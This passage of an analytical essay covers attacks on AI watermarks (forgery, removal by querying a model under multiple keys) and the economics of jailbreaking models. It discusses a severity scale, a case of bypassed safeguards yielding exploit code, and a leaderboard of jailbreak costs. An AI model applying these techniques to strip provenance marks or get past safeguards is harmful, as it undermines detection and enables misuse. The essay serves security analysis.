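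In tests on two small models, this method flagged 89.5% to 100% of altered texts, with false alarms on 1% of intact ones. Four ordinary watermarks, tested the same way, flagged at most 23.1% of altered texts. Changes near the end of a text are harder to catch because they disrupt little of the fragile mark. The tests randomly replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens, but a forger may need to change only one or two words. The detector also can't distinguish a forgery from an editor's correction.

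### Forged marks and doubts about the detector

*RLSpoofer* (2026) points out that piggybacking limits what a forger can write, because most of the original words have to stay. Forgers can watermark any text they like by querying the detector repeatedly as they write, or by collecting enough watermarked text to learn the pattern.

Defending against forgery can make removal easier. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024), a summary for general readers, describes a forgery attack that learned a watermark's pattern from 2.2 million tokens. It succeeded 91% of the time when the provider used one key, and 13% of the time when the provider switched between three. But when a provider uses many keys, an attacker can remove the watermark by requesting the next word repeatedly and choosing according to how often each answer comes up, because the effects of the different keys largely cancel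 out. With more than seven keys, this removed the watermark over 97% of the time and kept the text good.

To forge an image watermark, an attacker may need only one watermarked picture. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) trained a network, without using any real watermarks, to score clean photographs above copies with artificial waves, lines or noise added. The attacker adjusts the watermarked picture until the network scores it as clean, then subtracts the cleaned version from the watermarked one to estimate the watermark. The attacker can then add this estimate to any other picture.

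*WMCopier* (2025) describes an attacker who puts a provider's watermark on illegal or malicious images to get the provider blamed. This attacker still needs the images to look right, since visible flaws could reveal the forgery.

An attacker who wants to discredit the detector needs much less value from the pictures. Souček and colleagues warn that forged marks could flood detection systems with false positives. Suppose 1,000 AI pictures carry a genuine mark, and someone adds forged marks to 1,000 ordinary photographs. The detector finds all 2,000 marks, but only half of the marked pictures are AI-generated. The photographs can be of any subject and quality. Bulychev and colleagues note that re-watermarking can cause similar confusion about ownership, since whoever marks a picture last can plausibly claim to have made it.

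People can lose confidence in a detector even without an attack. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check a White House image for its SynthID watermark. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI in the image, but later called the same image an authentic photograph.

### When mediocre output is enough

Attackers who work in bulk can make up for poor quality with volume. Suppose a fraudster gets one reply for every 5,000 well-written messages and one for every 10,000 clumsy ones. Sending twice as many clumsy messages brings in the same number of replies, and adds little expense if messages cost almost nothing. A limit on the number of messages would hinder the fraudster more than lower quality would. Someone following a long laboratory procedure can't compensate this way, because two half-correct procedures don't add up to a correct one.

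Someone spreading a hoax may not need to remove its watermark. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (July 2026) described a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. It had spread widely on social media before fact-checkers at Snopes found its SynthID watermark, which was still intact. A more robust watermark would not have helped, but an earlier check might have, for example if the social media companies had looked for the mark when users uploaded the picture.

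### The attacker's next best choice

An attacker who does need good output has to choose between the damaged output and whatever else is available. How good the output would have been without the damage doesn't affect that choice. Let B be a model's normal accuracy, T the jailbreak tax, and O the accuracy of the best outside option. What the attacker gains from the jailbreak is

B(1 − T) − O

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model normally completes 90% of a set of tasks (B) and a jailbreak cuts that by a fifth, to 72%. If the best freely available model completes 60% (O), the jailbreak still gives the attacker a 12-percentage-point advantage. To remove that advantage, the relative loss from the jailbreak would have to be at least 1 − O/B, or about 33%.

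Now suppose someone releases a free model that completes 75%. The same jailbreak, with the same tax, becomes pointless, even though the developer of the strong model hasn't improved its safeguards. The attacker can use the free model instead and is better off than before.

The outside option also limits what any defense can achieve. In the original example, an attacker gets 90% with no safeguards in place, and 60% by using the free model when the safeguards are perfect. The best possible defense takes away 30 points, and only 15 after the new release. A developer who compares 90% with zero will greatly overestimate how much a safeguard prevents. The best attacks on the strongest models have brought T close to zero, so an attacker who jailbreaks one of these models often gains only the gap between it and the next best model.

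However, an average score can hide a large gap on the one task the attacker cares about. If only the strong model can do that task, O is zero for it, even if the free model does nearly as well overall.

### A severity scale that starts from the outside option

Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks makes this comparison explicit. It rates each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
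- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's examples range from a CJS-4 public prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks to a CJS-0 database attack found in common tutorials.

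Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output today would add nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A rating therefore needs a date and must be kept current. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise warns that today's advanced capability may become commonplace.

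The scale probably underrates help for beginners. Its capability axis gives the highest scores to output that helps experts, and its ease axis concerns skill with language models rather than hacking. A public tool is an alternative only for people who can use it, so a jailbroken model that explains a known technique may help a beginner a great deal even if it adds nothing for an expert.

A case from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to act on this comparison. Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities,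 and that all eight models the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

By that account, the bypass gave attackers little or nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The fix therefore inconvenienced ordinary users while, on Anthropic's own evidence, taking almost nothing away from attackers. It might still be worthwhile if someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks.

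The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that are both easy to jailbreak, and each counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool. Each could then rate the capability gain from its own jailbreak at zero, since fixing that one alone wouldn't help, and leave it unfixed. But attackers would lose a lot if both companies fixed theirs.

### One strong defense among weaker ones

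*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's July comparison of four leading models, shows how uneven safeguards are. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, which covered several kinds of weapons and cyberattacks. The cost in the table is for random search.

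| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal Grok jailbreak for cyberattacks alone at $24.

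An attacker who would be satisfied with any of the four models need only pay the lowest price, $58. Better safeguards on Claude or GPT wouldn't change that. If Grok's developer matched those safeguards, the price would rise to $278, and if Gemini's developer did too, it would exceed $14,000.

These prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work better against strong defenses but cost more to run. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that none exist.

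A strong defense still protects any capabilities that weaker models lack, even when someone jailbreaks those models. How much it protects depends on the subject. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, reported in July that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on its capability tests, while their security scores ran from 16 to 93. By those averages, an attacker gives up fairly little by switching to a poorly defended model. Hacking may be an exception, since Anthropic described the model underlying Fable 5 as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Strong safeguards can also slow attackers down. FAR.AI points out that someone who has to try several models may give up, or attract attention before finding one that works.

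Weak models can improve. The newer Grok 4.7 ranks third for security, with a score of 93.31, in a later, undated version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 Labs and FAR.AI use different tests, so we can't infer from this score what a jailbreak of Grok 4.7 would cost, but the cheapest option in July may no longer be the cheapest.

However, a developer can't strengthen copies of a model that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's method relied on such a model. Timm and colleagues decided what a harmful answer should contain by collecting answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public. An answer from one of the four tested models passed if it was relevant and compliant, and contained at least half of the harmful points on the resulting list. The test therefore shows that Grok and Gemini would provide much of what DeepSeek already provided, but not that they would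 provide anything more. Timm and colleagues didn't assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. If DeepSeek's answers are good enough for some attacker, improving the four models won't stop that attacker from using DeepSeek.
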